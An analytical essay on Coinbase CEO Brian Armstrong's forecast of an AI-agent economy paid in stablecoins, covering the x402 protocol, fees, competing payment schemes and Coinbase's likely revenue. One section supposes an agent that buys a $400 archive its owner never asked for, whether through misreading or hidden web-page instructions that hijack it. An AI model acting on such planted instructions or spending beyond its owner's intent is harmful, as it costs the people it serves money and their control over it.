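# Brian Armstrong's forecast of an AI agent economy running on crypto

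## From a first prediction to a payment protocol, 2023 to 2025

Brian Armstrong co-founded Coinbase in 2012 and still runs it. The company is the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, where more than 100 million users can buy, sell and store digital currencies such as bitcoin. Since 2023 Armstrong has predicted that AI programs will become customers too. He expects them to buy from each other and from people and to pay in crypto, and in 2026 he predicted that they would soon make more transactions than humans. Armstrong knows this field well, but he also has a financial interest in the forecast, because Coinbase sells tools for these payments and receives part of the income from the currency that most of them use.

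### Agents, wallets and digital dollars

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own. For example, if someone asks for a market report, the agent works out which sources it needs, fetches them and writes the report. Scripts that follow fixed instructions and ordinary trading bots are not agents in this sense. Agents get much of what they need through APIs, which let one program request data or a service from another. Many API providers charge for access.

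Crypto payments are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together; "onchain" means recorded on such a ledger. To move funds, the holder needs a wallet, which is a cryptographic key and the software for using it. A transfer goes through if it carries a valid signature made with the key, whether a person or a program signed it. Most of the case for agents using crypto starts from that fact.

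Bitcoin's price swings too much for routine shopping, so these payments mostly use a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The relevant one here is USDC, which the company Circle issues. Nemil Dalal, who leads Coinbase's developer platform and once ran USDC there, explained how it works in *402 Payment Required*, a mid-2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A customer gives the issuer $10, and the issuer puts the money in a bank account or short-term government debt and creates 10 USDC. Whoever later returns the tokens gets the dollars back. Dalal acknowledged that holders "absolutely have to trust someone", namely the issuer, to keep the reserves it reports.

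Base is a blockchain network that Coinbase launched in 2023 on top of an older network, Ethereum. It processes transactions itself and periodically writes a summary of them to Ethereum. This has made transfers cheap, because a summary takes up far less of Ethereum's limited space than recording each transaction there. Dalal said an onchain transaction cost two to five dollars in 2017 and at times $100 or more when demand spiked in later years. He put the cost on Base in 2025 at one or two cents, and elsewhere in the same conversation at less than a cent. He said most of the fall had come in the previous six to twelve months, so when Armstrong first made his prediction, the cheap transfers it depends on were barely available.

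### Armstrong's first statements

In Decrypt's *Coinbase CEO* (2023), an interview dated 2 December, Armstrong said he expected "more and more AI agents" and that they would have to pay for things like information and API calls. He found it hard to picture them "paying each other with Visa, or something like that", and thought they would probably use "a digitally native currency like crypto".

This argument is thin. Armstrong appealed to what is hard to imagine, and he gave no date or quantity for the prediction in the remarks Decrypt quoted. He also described agents as "essentially bots", a looser definition than the one above. Bots had been trading on blockchains for years, so part of the forecast was already true in 2023 if they count as agents. Almost none of it was true under the stricter definition. Dalal thought that perhaps only a handful of AI agents in the world had a wallet before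 Coinbase released AgentKit, its toolkit for giving them one, in 2024.

On 30 August 2024, Armstrong wrote on X that Coinbase had that week "witnessed our first AI to AI crypto transaction". One AI had used crypto to buy tokens from another. These were not crypto tokens but the small units of text that a language model reads and writes, so the buyer was paying for another model's output. Marginal Revolution reproduced the post in *Crypto is the Money for AIs* (2024).

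In the same post, Armstrong wrote that "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets", and that with a wallet they could use USDC on Base to pay people, merchants or each other. He thought agents left alone for a few days got so little useful work done for two reasons. The models were not yet good enough, and the agents had no means of payment, so they could not rent computing power from Amazon, book a flight or a hotel, read a paywalled scientific article or call a paid API. He called the transfers "instant, global, and free", although Dalal quoted a fee of a cent or two a year later. A company can absorb that fee for its users.

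It is hard to establish how much of the transaction people had arranged. Armstrong gave no price, named neither agent and did not explain who had set up the exchange. DailyAI's *Coinbase CEO reveals first AI-to-AI crypto transaction* (2024) remarked on how little detail there was. Some coverage added details. The Defiant's *Coinbase Says it Unlocked First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction* said that the transaction "didn't involve humans", which Armstrong had not claimed. BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Announces Its First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction on Base Sepolia Network* said that it took place on Base's test network, where the tokens have no value, and that the agent's wallet was filled from a "faucet", a service that gives out free test tokens.

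BeInCrypto probably described a Coinbase sample app by mistake. Its account, which would mean that no money changed hands, contradicts Armstrong's "USDC on Base" and closely matches the app that Coinbase's *Incentivized AI Learning* walks developers through. In that app, the developer's code creates a wallet, fills it from the faucet and sends a person 0.00000001 test ether as a reward for giving feedback to an AI. The code fixes both the amount and the timing, so the payment is scripted.

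Coinbase's *Empowering AI agents with programmable MPC Wallets* (2024), a post of 11 September, mentions the first AI-to-AI payments happening "out in the wild", which suggests that outside developers made them. As DailyAI described, a person created the wallet Coinbase was offering at the time, put money in and gave the agent access. The most likely explanation, though a tentative one, is that people built and funded the agents on both sides. It is unknown whether either model decided anything about the purchase.

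### How an x402 payment works

A wallet lets an agent send money, but the agent still needs to know what a service costs and where to pay, and the seller needs a way to match the transfer to a request. Dalal said that developers who had used AgentKit kept asking for a way for their agents to pay for goods or APIs directly, and those requests led to x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025.

The name refers to a status code from the early web. When a browser requests a page, the server's reply carries a code, such as 404 for "Not Found". The designers of HTTP, the web's request protocol, also reserved 402 for "Payment Required", but no standard way to pay ever came with it. According to Dalal, a standard would have needed the card networks to cooperate, and websites turned to card forms and advertising. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes an earlier use of the code for crypto,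 L402, which ties it to Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments. Coinbase's newer protocol is not bound to one currency or blockchain.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) uses the example of an agent that wants a weather forecast from a paid API. The purchase runs like this:

1. The agent sends the weather service an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies with "402 Payment Required" and its terms: the price, here 0.01 USDC, the network, here Base, and the address to pay.
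3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer authorization, a message that states the amount, the recipient and a deadline. It also contains a one-time number, so that nobody can use the signature twice. The agent then sends its original request again with the signed message attached. No money has moved yet.
4. The server hands the message to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the funds behind it, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The USDC goes from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
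5. The server sends the forecast, along with a receipt for the payment.

The agent does not need a password, a card number or an account with the weather service. The facilitator pays the network fee, so the agent's wallet only needs to hold USDC. The facilitator cannot raise the price or redirect the money, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient. Sellers can also check payments themselves, according to documentation from Circle, USDC's issuer, but then they have to deal with the blockchain directly. Coinbase and others run facilitators, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 21 in a public index in August 2026.

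Steps 4 and 5 can come in either order, but each order puts one party at risk. In the version Dalal described for AI computing, where the seller cannot know the cost in advance, the server checks the signed payment, does the work and only then submits the transfer. A buyer who empties the wallet in the meantime gets the work for free. If the transfer comes first, the buyer depends on the seller to deliver, and blockchain payments are not reversible by default. *Five Attacks* reports a test on Base's test network in which someone else got the signed transfer onto the chain before the facilitator did. The server answered with another 402, and the buyer had paid without getting the service. Among the software projects that Jin and colleagues examined, the usual repair for payment failures was to protect sellers by blocking delivery until the transfer had succeeded.

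The buyer doesn't have to show at any point in the exchange that it is an AI agent. A fixed script or a person with a browser wallet can sign the same message. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), a study of x402's payment records, describes the client as "often" an agent, and the protocol's design doesn't support a stronger claim. Dalal presented this as a deliberate division of labor in which x402 is "just the payment rails" and others can add identity checks or reputation systems.

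The 402 reply and the repeated request travel over the web and leave no trace on the blockchain, which records only a USDC transfer that one party signed and another submitted. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that this transfer looks the same as any other authorized USDC transfer, including those unrelated to x402. Researchers can narrow the search to transfers submitted by known facilitators, as Jin and colleagues did. This identifies the protocol fairly well but doesn't show what kind of buyer signed. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* also warns that one operator can control many paying and receiving wallets, so what looks like a busy market onchain may be one party paying itself. Anyone who uses a count of x402 payments as evidence for Armstrong's forecast has to address both problems.

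### What a one-cent purchase costs

Card fees strengthen Armstrong's remark about Visa. Jin and colleagues cite a standard US rate of 2.9% plus $0.30 for online card payments at Stripe, a large payment processor. On the one-cent weather forecast, the seller would owe about 30 cents, or 30 times the price, nearly all of it from the fixed fee. A transfer on Base costs less than a cent, by Dalal's lower figure.

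At that rate, nobody will sell single one-cent API calls by card. But Base is also expensive for payments this small. A fee of half a cent would take half of a one-cent price, and Dalal's higher figure of one or two cents would take all of it. The facilitator pays this fee initially, but someone ultimately has to bear it. Circle addresses this with Nanopayments, which lets buyers spend from a balance they hold in Circle's system without paying a network fee on each purchase.

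The card fee also shrinks quickly as a share of the price as prices rise. On a $10 purchase it is 59 cents, or about 6%, and on a $300 plane ticket it is $9, or 3%. Flights and hotels were on Armstrong's 2024 list of things agents could not buy. A merchant might well want to save the $9, but that general argument for stablecoins over cards applies equally when a person buys the ticket. Cards also benefit the buyer, because part of the fee pays for handling fraud and disputes, as Dalal conceded when his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised the point.

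Sellers have long been able to spread the fixed fee over many tiny purchases by selling credit in bulk. A customer who buys $10 of credit by card can make 1,000 one-cent calls, and the fee is about 0.06 cents per call. This suits a program that uses the same few services all day. Dalal replied that agents will not behave like that, because an agent "may go here for one query, and here for another", and it makes no sense to open a prepaid account with each seller for one question. That seems right, but it means the advantage of x402 over cards depends on agents making many small purchases from many different sellers, which in mid-2025 was a guess about how they would behave.

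### From Coinbase to the Linux Foundation

Coinbase published x402 as an open standard, and *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) stresses that anyone can build a client, a server or a facilitator without permission. Dalal said a seller could add x402 to an existing API with about one line of JavaScript. Coinbase's developer platform would handle the blockchain side and, if sellers wanted, convert the proceeds to dollars in a bank account.

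The first large partner was Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for many websites. In September 2025 it and Coinbase announced a foundation for the protocol. According to Genfinity (2026), a crypto news site, Cloudflare at the same time built x402 into its toolkit for making agents and into its servers for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Stripe added support for USDC payments on Base in February 2026, if the date in Value The Markets' *Coinbase's x402 Protocol Reaches 100 Million Transactions in Record Time* is right. Stripe's support is striking because the case against cards rests on Stripe's own card rate. But Stripe is not relying on x402 alone. In *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, a company talk, Stripe staff also demonstrate a checkout in which the agent passes the seller a secure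 payment credential without a 402 reply.

On 2 April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software, announced that it would house the x402 Foundation, to which Coinbase was contributing the protocol. Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe had developed the foundation together. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) reported that another 20 companies were joining, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, and described x402 as one of at least two standards competing for payments between machines. The foundation began work on 14 July with 40 members, according to *Linux Foundation launches x402 Foundation with 40 members* (Salivio, 2026). Joining costs a company much less than rebuilding its checkout, so the membership list is better evidence that companies are interested in x402 than that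 they use it.

Visa, Mastercard and American Express are on it. The Linux Foundation intends the protocol to carry several types of payment, "from traditional cards to stablecoins". That would let an agent respond to a 402 by paying with the kind of card that Armstrong could not imagine it using.

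## The 2026 forecast and the argument for it

In 2023 and 2024 Armstrong predicted only that agents would pay in crypto. In 2026 he also began to predict how many agents there would be and how much they would transact. His wording varied, sometimes in ways that changed the meaning.

### What Armstrong said in 2026

On 12 February, during Coinbase's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Armstrong told investors, "I believe that stablecoins will be the default payment method for AI agents." This prediction is about which money agents will use, so it could come true even if there were very few agents. He based it on speed and cost, saying that crypto can move funds anywhere "in under a second for less than a cent".

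The best-known version of Armstrong's forecast is a post on X from 9 March: "Very soon, there are going to be more AI agents than humans making transactions." He wrote that agents can't open a bank account, "but they can own a crypto wallet". Kennedy (2026), in *When AI agents start making payments*, thought the post looked at first like a typical Silicon Valley provocation but pointed to a real tension. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the post: banks must verify a customer's identity, and software cannot pass that check, but anyone or anything can generate the key for a wallet.

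On 26 July Armstrong responded to people who advise crypto workers to switch to AI, calling that advice "zero sum, scarcity thinking". According to an article carried by the brokerage Webull, he compared crypto to electricity and the internet, as infrastructure that the next technology will run on. He wrote that agents "will eventually transact far more per day than all humans combined". In his March post he had written "very soon" rather than "eventually", but he was referring to the number of agents, not how much they transact.

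Four days later, in Coinbase's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Presentation* (2026), he said that "there will soon be more AI agents than humans in the world". This version drops the condition that the agents make transactions, so an agent that only sorts email would count.

The same day, an independent analyst asked him about new sources of revenue, including payments by agents. Armstrong replied, in Coinbase's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings AMA Call* (2026), that it was "still very early days" for agentic finance, or AiFi, his name for agents paying, trading, borrowing and managing money. He had no "specific numbers or forecasts to share". In November he was still describing it as early, according to EconoTimes' *Armstrong Says Agentic Finance Could Shape Finance’s Future*. This is consistent with expecting a tiny market to become enormous, but Armstrong has given no figures for the growth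 in between, so an investor would have nothing to measure his progress against in a year's time.

The largest number comes from Armstrong's podcast interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The firm's *HIGHLIGHTS* says that the two discuss "why stablecoins could grow 100x or even 1000x" and how agents already transact on blockchains. The multiple applies to all stablecoins, so it isn't a forecast of what agents will spend. It is also much larger than the growth Armstrong described to investors in February, when he said that about half of 1% of global GDP ran "on crypto rails" and that this could reach 10% or 20% in the next decade, an increase of 20 to 40 times. On the same measure, a thousandfold increase would equal five times global GDP.

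### Agents, payments and dollars

Accounts of the forecast often confuse the number of agents, the number of payments and the amount of money. Parameter, a crypto news site, describes the March post as a vision of agents "overtaking humans in financial activity", although Armstrong had only compared how many agents and how many humans would be making transactions. One of these quantities can be large while another is small. An agent that buys 10,000 one-cent API calls in a day spends $100, but it makes as many payments as a person who pays for two things a day makes in almost 14 years.

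Whether agents outnumber people depends mostly on how each group is defined. If trading bots qualify, as they would under Armstrong's loose description from 2023, agents were making transactions long before his forecast. He also didn't say whether he was comparing agents with everyone who makes payments or with the far smaller number who make them onchain. The Defiant reported 480,000 agents using x402 in April 2026, a tiny number compared with the billions of people who make payments. A developer can run a thousand copies of one agent at almost no cost, which inflates any count. The prediction may already have come true under a loose enough definition, but it was far from true that spring under a strict one.

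Agents have the best chance of overtaking people in the number of payments, since software can pay for every request it makes. But this number depends heavily on how sellers bill. If the agent above buys $100 of credit and draws it down, it makes one payment instead of 10,000, for the same service at the same total price. Some predictions are hard to take literally. Asianet Newsable reports that Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, thinks agents could make millions of times as many payments as people do. If each person makes one payment a day, even one million times as many would mean more than 90 billion payments a second.

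Armstrong has also made a claim about value. Stephanie reports in *AI agents could outspend humans, Coinbase CEO says* that he said agents could create an economy larger than human commerce. This is the most ambitious version of his forecast and also the most hedged, because he uses "could" here and "will" in the others. The July post might also be a claim about value, since "transact far more" can mean more payments or more dollars.

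Even a dollar figure would need careful interpretation. Armstrong estimated in July that Base had carried about $32 trillion of stablecoin transfers in 12 months, roughly the annual output of the United States. Very little of that can have been purchases by people or agents. Traders move the same dollars back and forth many times, so agents could exceed humans in dollar volume through trading alone.

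None of the versions has a date. A forecast of "soon" can't turn out to be wrong, and Armstrong has not yet said by what year he would consider it to have failed.

### The bank-account argument

The case Armstrong makes for crypto, as opposed to the case for agents in general, has stayed much the same since 2024. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. An AI agent cannot open a bank account.
2. It can hold a crypto wallet.
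3. It will need to make payments that are instant, that cross borders and that are often very small.
4. Therefore it will pay in crypto.

Armstrong is right that agents cannot open bank accounts. A US bank has to know who its customer is, and the customer has to be a person or a legal entity such as a company. Armstrong said in July that agents can't sign up for an account "today", which allows for the rules to change, but nothing suggests that they will change soon.

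This settles little, because an agent doesn't need its own bank account to make payments. It can spend from its owner's account if the owner delegates the authority and the seller can recognize that authority, just as an employee can buy plane tickets with a company card. By the time of the March post, several large companies had published ways to do this.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the owner is present, they sign a mandate for the exact basket and price. To let the agent buy something later on its own, they sign one stating what it may buy and within what limits. The agent can then pay by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

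OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in the same month. A shopper approves a purchase inside ChatGPT, and the merchant receives a payment token that only it can use, up to a set amount. The merchant then charges the token much like an ordinary card. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes, in which the agent gets a substitute card number with the owner's spending limits attached. None of these schemes requires the agent to have its own account, because the owner already has one.

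Stripe has also developed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with Tempo, a blockchain company. MPP is the closest rival to x402, since in both protocols the seller's server replies to a request with a 402 status code and a price. Unlike x402, MPP was built from the start to take cards as well as stablecoins, which matters for Armstrong's argument.

Coinbase's own service for agents also works by delegation. According to EconoTimes, account holders define what an authorized agent may do, including trading and making payments. Coinbase has to verify those account holders, just as a bank does. The agent acts for a verified person, as it would with a card, so its inability to pass an identity check is not the reason it uses crypto.

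The premise still holds for agents that have no owner able or willing to lend them an account. Some developers live in countries where cards are hard to get, and some may want agents that run for months with their own funds. The premise is also stronger for sellers than for buyers, a point Armstrong rarely makes. He expects agents to "hire each other", and an agent that sells its work needs a way to get paid. A seller who wants to take cards has to pass a payment processor's checks, and processors don't accept businesses from every country. With a wallet, the seller can take USDC within minutes. Delegated cards don't help a seller who can't pass those checks, but an owner who can pass them can collect money for an agent as easily as spend it.

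An agent can also hold a wallet, though saying it "owns" one is a stretch, since the law does not treat software as something that can own property. The wallet avoids an identity check only at the moment of payment. Someone has to convert dollars into crypto to fund it, someone usually wants to convert the crypto back into dollars later, and the exchanges that do this check identities. Circle can also freeze USDC at a particular address. So the agent still depends on regulated companies, even if it never deals with one directly.

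Armstrong also argues that agents cannot wait for standard transaction times or be limited to one country. But when an agent pays by card, the payment is usually approved in seconds, even though the seller may wait days for the money. Brazil's Pix and India's UPI already move money between bank accounts within seconds. Cards also work across borders, typically for an extra fee. Stablecoins are probably better for a seller abroad who wants the money the same day, which is one reason they have appealed to human businesses too.

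### When very small payments favor crypto

Prepaid credit removes most of cards' disadvantage on very small payments if the agent buys repeatedly from the same seller. At Stripe's standard rate, a $20 top-up costs $0.88 in fees and buys 2,000 one-cent calls. Paying for the same calls one at a time onchain would cost $10 in fees if each transfer costs half a cent.

The comparison reverses if the agent makes each call to a different seller. Then 2,000 separate card charges cost about $600 in fees, thirty times the value of everything the agent bought, while the onchain cost is still $10. For cases in between, suppose the agent spends its $20 across *n* sellers and tops up once with each. The card fees come to

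$0.58 + $0.30 × *n*

and the onchain fees don't depend on *n* at all. With transfers at half a cent, cards are cheaper for up to 31 sellers. If a transfer costs a tenth of a cent, they are cheaper for only up to four. This leaves out the bother of opening all those accounts and the credit that the agent never gets around to using, both of which count against cards.

So Armstrong's best reply is the one Dalal gave for x402, that agents will buy from many different sellers. An agent planning a shipment might want a tide table from a port in Chile, a customs record from Vietnam and a translation from another agent that came online yesterday. Each costs a few cents, and the buyer may never use any of these sellers again. It has no account with them, and they may have no way to take cards. x402 handles such purchases well. It is hard to think of a card scheme that would, and mandates and payment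 tokens don't help, since they change who may approve a charge but not the fixed fee.

An intermediary that holds one prepaid balance and pays many sellers from it could get around this without a blockchain. OpenRouter already does this for AI models, giving customers one account and one credit balance for models from many companies. Circle's Nanopayments also relies on a prepaid balance. However, an intermediary takes a cut and decides who may sell, and it is unlikely to have signed up the port in Chile. The case for crypto is strongest for sellers that no intermediary carries. Nobody knows how much of their shopping agents will do with such sellers, but Armstrong's forecast of a "default payment method" requires it to be a lot.

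The forecast also depends on what agents will want from a payment method. On the July call, the analyst and podcast host Austin Hankwitz suggested to Armstrong that an agent "has no brand loyalty" and optimizes only for cost and latency, which would force Coinbase to compete on price. Armstrong thought agents would probably care about much the same things as people, and listed reliability, safety and compliance alongside price. That is a reasonable answer about Coinbase's profits, but it weakens his larger forecast. People have had cheap stablecoin transfers for a couple of years and most still shop with cards, so if agents want the same things as people, many of them will use cards too.

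### Who authorized the payment, and who pays for a mistake

Buyers also want protection most when they buy from strangers, and a wallet offers very little. Its signature covers the amount and the recipient but doesn't show what the owner asked for. Suppose an owner tells an agent to get the weather for a hiking trip, and the agent buys a $400 archive of satellite images. The agent may have misread the request, or hidden instructions on a web page may have hijacked it. The signature would look the same in either case, and also if the owner had wanted the archive.

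AP2's mandates are meant to fill this gap by preserving what the owner agreed to. Mastercard and Google have also worked together on Verifiable Intent, which Parameter describes as a system for tracking transactions that an AI initiates. A signed mandate could accompany a stablecoin payment as well as a card payment, and AP2 has an extension for x402. But the owner would then have to identify themselves and set limits, and the agent would no longer be the one in Armstrong's argument, which has only a key.

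A record of what the owner wanted still doesn't decide who bears the loss. US law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. The protection for debit cards and bank transfers generally doesn't cover payments by someone the consumer gave access to, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop allowing that person's payments. Lawmakers wrote that rule with relatives and employees in mind. Whether it applies to an AI agent that makes a mistake is unclear, so the owner might be stuck with the satellite images even after paying by debit card. If the payment comes from a wallet that the owner controls directly, there is no bank to dispute it with.

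A bank can reverse a disputed card charge, but after an onchain payment the buyer normally gets the money back only if the seller chooses to send it. Developers can add escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until the goods arrive. Nobody will bother with escrow for a one-cent API call, where the loss hardly matters, but losing the price of a flight matters a great deal.

US bank supervisors took up AI agents in the autumn of 2026, with a focus on banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported on 13 October that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter. A day later, *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that US and European regulators were scrutinizing agents along with banks' cybersecurity and ability to recover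 from serious disruptions.

In early November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, released a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and includes payments among the activities examiners should look at. The framework has sections on human control, accountability and audit records, and it sorts agents into illustrative risk tiers. Newsroom America (2026) notes that the framework is a resource for examiners and does not set new expectations for banks. It covers banks' own use of AI, so it does not help an agent become a bank's customer.

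In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators are examining banks' policies on who pays for AI agents' mistakes, including whether lenders are acting unfairly. Banks presumably write such policies because they expect agents to spend from customers' ordinary accounts, a possibility Armstrong's argument leaves out.

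## What Coinbase has built and what it could earn

Coinbase's products for agents, like the banks' policies, are designed on the assumption that a person or company is behind each agent. Coinbase released four of them in 2026, and they differ mainly in whose money the agent can access.

Agentic Wallets, launched in February, gives an agent its own wallet. The owner puts money in and caps the agent's spending per session and per transaction. Within those caps, the agent can send USDC, trade tokens and pay x402 sellers without anyone's approval. Coinbase keeps the wallet's key on its own systems, where the model can't access it, so a hijacked agent can't leak it, though it can still spend up to the caps.

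Coinbase for Agents followed in June and works with the owner's existing Coinbase account, under permissions the owner sets. In August Coinbase let agents trade stocks, and in November it released a plugin that let customers use its services inside ChatGPT. The owner's permissions presumably apply in both cases, limiting how much an agent can lose.

Amazon may bring in more agents than any of these. In Coinbase's *First Quarter 2026 Analyst Call* (2026), held on 7 May, executives announced a partnership with Amazon, whose Bedrock AgentCore service lets developers build and run agents. Shan Aggarwal, Coinbase's chief business officer, said these developers could now give their agents wallets already set up for USDC and Base. Aggarwal described x402 as a marketplace that needs both sellers who accept payments and people who equip agents to make them. The Amazon deal helps bring in the second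 group.

### Trading for an owner

Most of what Coinbase added after February helps agents manage their owners' money, whereas Armstrong's larger forecast is that agents will hire and pay each other. If an agent sells some bitcoin and buys an index fund because its owner asked it to, the owner is still the customer and might have made the same trade by hand. Such trades would count toward Armstrong's March prediction about how many agents make transactions, so that prediction could come true even if agents never bought anything from each other.

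Trading is also the soonest way an agent could earn Coinbase noticeable money. In the third quarter of 2026, Coinbase's customers traded $134.5 billion of crypto on its spot market, where they buy and sell the tokens themselves. Transaction revenue was $590.2 million, according to the earnings presentation that Coinbase filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as reported in 品傳媒's *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026). A quarter of that revenue came from derivatives and prediction markets, according to Srinivasan's *Coinbase Q3 revenue drops 35% as derivatives, prediction markets gain ground* (2026). The rest comes to roughly $3.30 for every $1,000 traded on the spot market. Coinbase would need about 330 x402 payments, at a fee of one cent each, to earn as much as it does from one $1,000 trade. The $3.30 average understates what an ordinary customer pays, because institutions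 do most of the trading and pay much lower rates.

Stock trading is an exception. Alesia Haas, Coinbase's chief financial officer, told analysts in May that the company was not then making money from stock trading and offered it to build a closer relationship with customers. Unless that has changed, agents that trade stocks earn Coinbase little directly.

### Fees on Base

Coinbase can earn money in two ways when agents pay for things. It collects a fee on each Base transaction and receives part of the interest on the reserves behind USDC.

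An analyst asked about both on 30 July, in Coinbase's *Second Quarter 2026 Analyst Call* (2026). Haas replied that agents would make money for Coinbase in the same ways people do. The company collects the network fee when agents use Base, and gets its usual income under the contract with Circle when they use USDC. Haas said there was "no specific monetization at this time that's unique to the agentic stack". Armstrong, on a separate call that day, gave no figures for agentic finance either.

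Haas also said that revenue from Base was "not material yet" and that the fee was under a penny per transaction. Coinbase doesn't publish Base's total revenue, but Haas said it is included in "other transaction revenue". In its SEC filing for the second quarter, Coinbase (2026) reported $47.4 million in that category, or 3.9% of total revenue, so Base earned at most that much from all its users, including traders. The category was 11% smaller than a year earlier, so any growth in agents' payments had not been enough to increase it.

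The share that comes from x402 must be far smaller. Researchers counted 136.7 million x402 settlements over 280 days. Suppose that all of them took place on Base and that each paid a full cent, which is more than Haas's figure. The calculation is then

136.7 million × $0.01 = $1.37 million

for the whole 280 days. Coinbase's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $1.22 billion, so the company took in that much about every two and a half hours.

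Even this overstates what Coinbase gains. Coinbase runs one of the largest facilitators, and when that facilitator submits a payment, Coinbase pays the fee to its own network, so it takes in no new money unless it charges the seller. Base also has to pay Ethereum to store its summaries.

For x402 fees to reach 1% of Coinbase's third-quarter revenue, agents would have to make about 13 million payments a day, at a fee of one cent each. The average over those 280 days was about 490,000 a day. Such a young protocol could grow 27-fold, but fees are likely to fall as it grows. Armstrong's case for crypto depends on very cheap payments, and Coinbase earns less from each payment as fees fall.

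### Interest on USDC

Coinbase's stablecoin revenue, which is its share of the interest that Circle earns on USDC's reserves, was $307 million in the third quarter, about a quarter of Coinbase's total revenue. Armstrong says Coinbase gets about half of USDC's economics. The split depends on where the tokens are held. Coinbase keeps most of the income on USDC held by its own customers, and an analyst on one of Coinbase's two July calls described the split on USDC held elsewhere as "50/50". Haas said on the other call that Coinbase had already met the conditions for the contract to renew on the same terms.

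Coinbase depends heavily on this arrangement. It disclosed in the second-quarter filing that one unnamed counterparty accounted for 26% of its revenue, up from 22% a year earlier. The counterparty is almost certainly Circle. In the second quarter of 2025, Coinbase earned $308.9 million in stablecoin revenue and another $23.6 million on stablecoins it held itself, together 22% of its total revenue, which matches the share in the filing.

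Agents would therefore matter to Coinbase mainly through the amount of USDC they hold, which has little to do with how many payments they make. A dollar of USDC earns interest from the day it is issued until the day it is redeemed, and it earns the same amount however often it changes hands.

Coinbase's customers held an average of $22 billion of USDC in the third quarter, about 30% of all USDC, which puts the total at about $73 billion. At that quarter's pace, Coinbase's stablecoin revenue would be $1.23 billion a year, or about $1.70 for every $100 of USDC in existence. If each of the 480,000 agents that The Defiant reported in April kept $100 of USDC in its wallet, Coinbase would earn about $800,000 a year from them at that average rate.

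The prospects look better if agents take over a lot of ordinary shopping. In July the analyst Andrew Jeffrey of William Blair brought up a McKinsey estimate that put agentic commerce at $3 trillion to $5 trillion, and asked whether such numbers were "anybody's best guess". Haas declined to give an outlook. But it is possible to work out what the lower figure would mean if agents paid all $3 trillion in USDC over a year. The average amount of USDC in use would be

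$3 trillion × (days between creation and redemption ÷ 365)

| Time each dollar stays in USDC | Average balance | Coinbase's income per year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $0.3 billion | $6 million |
| One day | $8 billion | $140 million |
| One week | $58 billion | $960 million |

These calculations use the same $1.70 per $100 and assume that the balances are new, not USDC that people already held. If agents' money stayed in USDC for a week, it would add about 20% to Coinbase's revenue, but if it stayed for only an hour, it would add too little for investors to notice. An owner who wants to limit what an agent can lose by mistake will keep little money in its wallet, and a seller who needs dollars for rent will convert quickly. Fast, cheap conversion is one of the attractions of stablecoins, but it reduces the balances that Coinbase earns money from. Coinbase does best if sellers leave their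 earnings in USDC and spend them onchain, as they might if many of them were agents too.

Coinbase also gives away part of this income. Haas said most of the USDC on Coinbase's platform is in a program that pays customers rewards for holding it. The company books the rewards as a marketing expense, so they don't reduce the revenue figures above. A large partner can get a much larger share. Hyperliquid, a crypto trading platform, agreed to hold roughly 90% of its USDC at Coinbase, about $4 billion when the companies announced the deal. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked Coinbase whether about 90% of the income from that USDC went back to Hyperliquid, and Aggarwal said the figure was "a little bit lower than that".

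Ken Worthington of JPMorgan concluded on the other call that a third party with enough USDC can claim most of the income on it. Haas answered that Coinbase was happy to share income to make USDC more widely used. A company that controls the wallets of millions of agents could likewise ask for Hyperliquid's terms, and Coinbase might then keep only slightly more than a tenth of the income on the agents' balances.

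### Whether agents would be loyal

Coinbase had told investors that people choose it because they trust it most, not because it is cheapest. In July, Austin Hankwitz asked whether that trust would carry over to agents, which he said have no brand loyalty and will choose on cost and speed.

Armstrong replied that agents would care about much the same things as people, and that Base was already competitive on price. He said agents would pick dependable infrastructure, "just like they might choose AWS", Amazon's cloud service.

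The AWS comparison helps Armstrong, but for a different reason than the one intended. Developers usually choose the cloud service their software runs on, and they will often choose the agent's wallet too. In an x402 purchase, the seller also states which network and currency it accepts before the agent can choose, so an agent that selects only on cost may have just one option. Hankwitz and Armstrong both assumed the agent has more choice than it usually does.

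That makes defaults valuable, which is why the Amazon partnership matters. A developer who gets a wallet already set up for USDC and Base may never look for an alternative. But Amazon could change the default, and a developer who runs millions of payments a day has good reason to compare prices. Trust in Coinbase's brand would affect that developer's choice, but probably less than it affects a person's choice of where to keep their savings.

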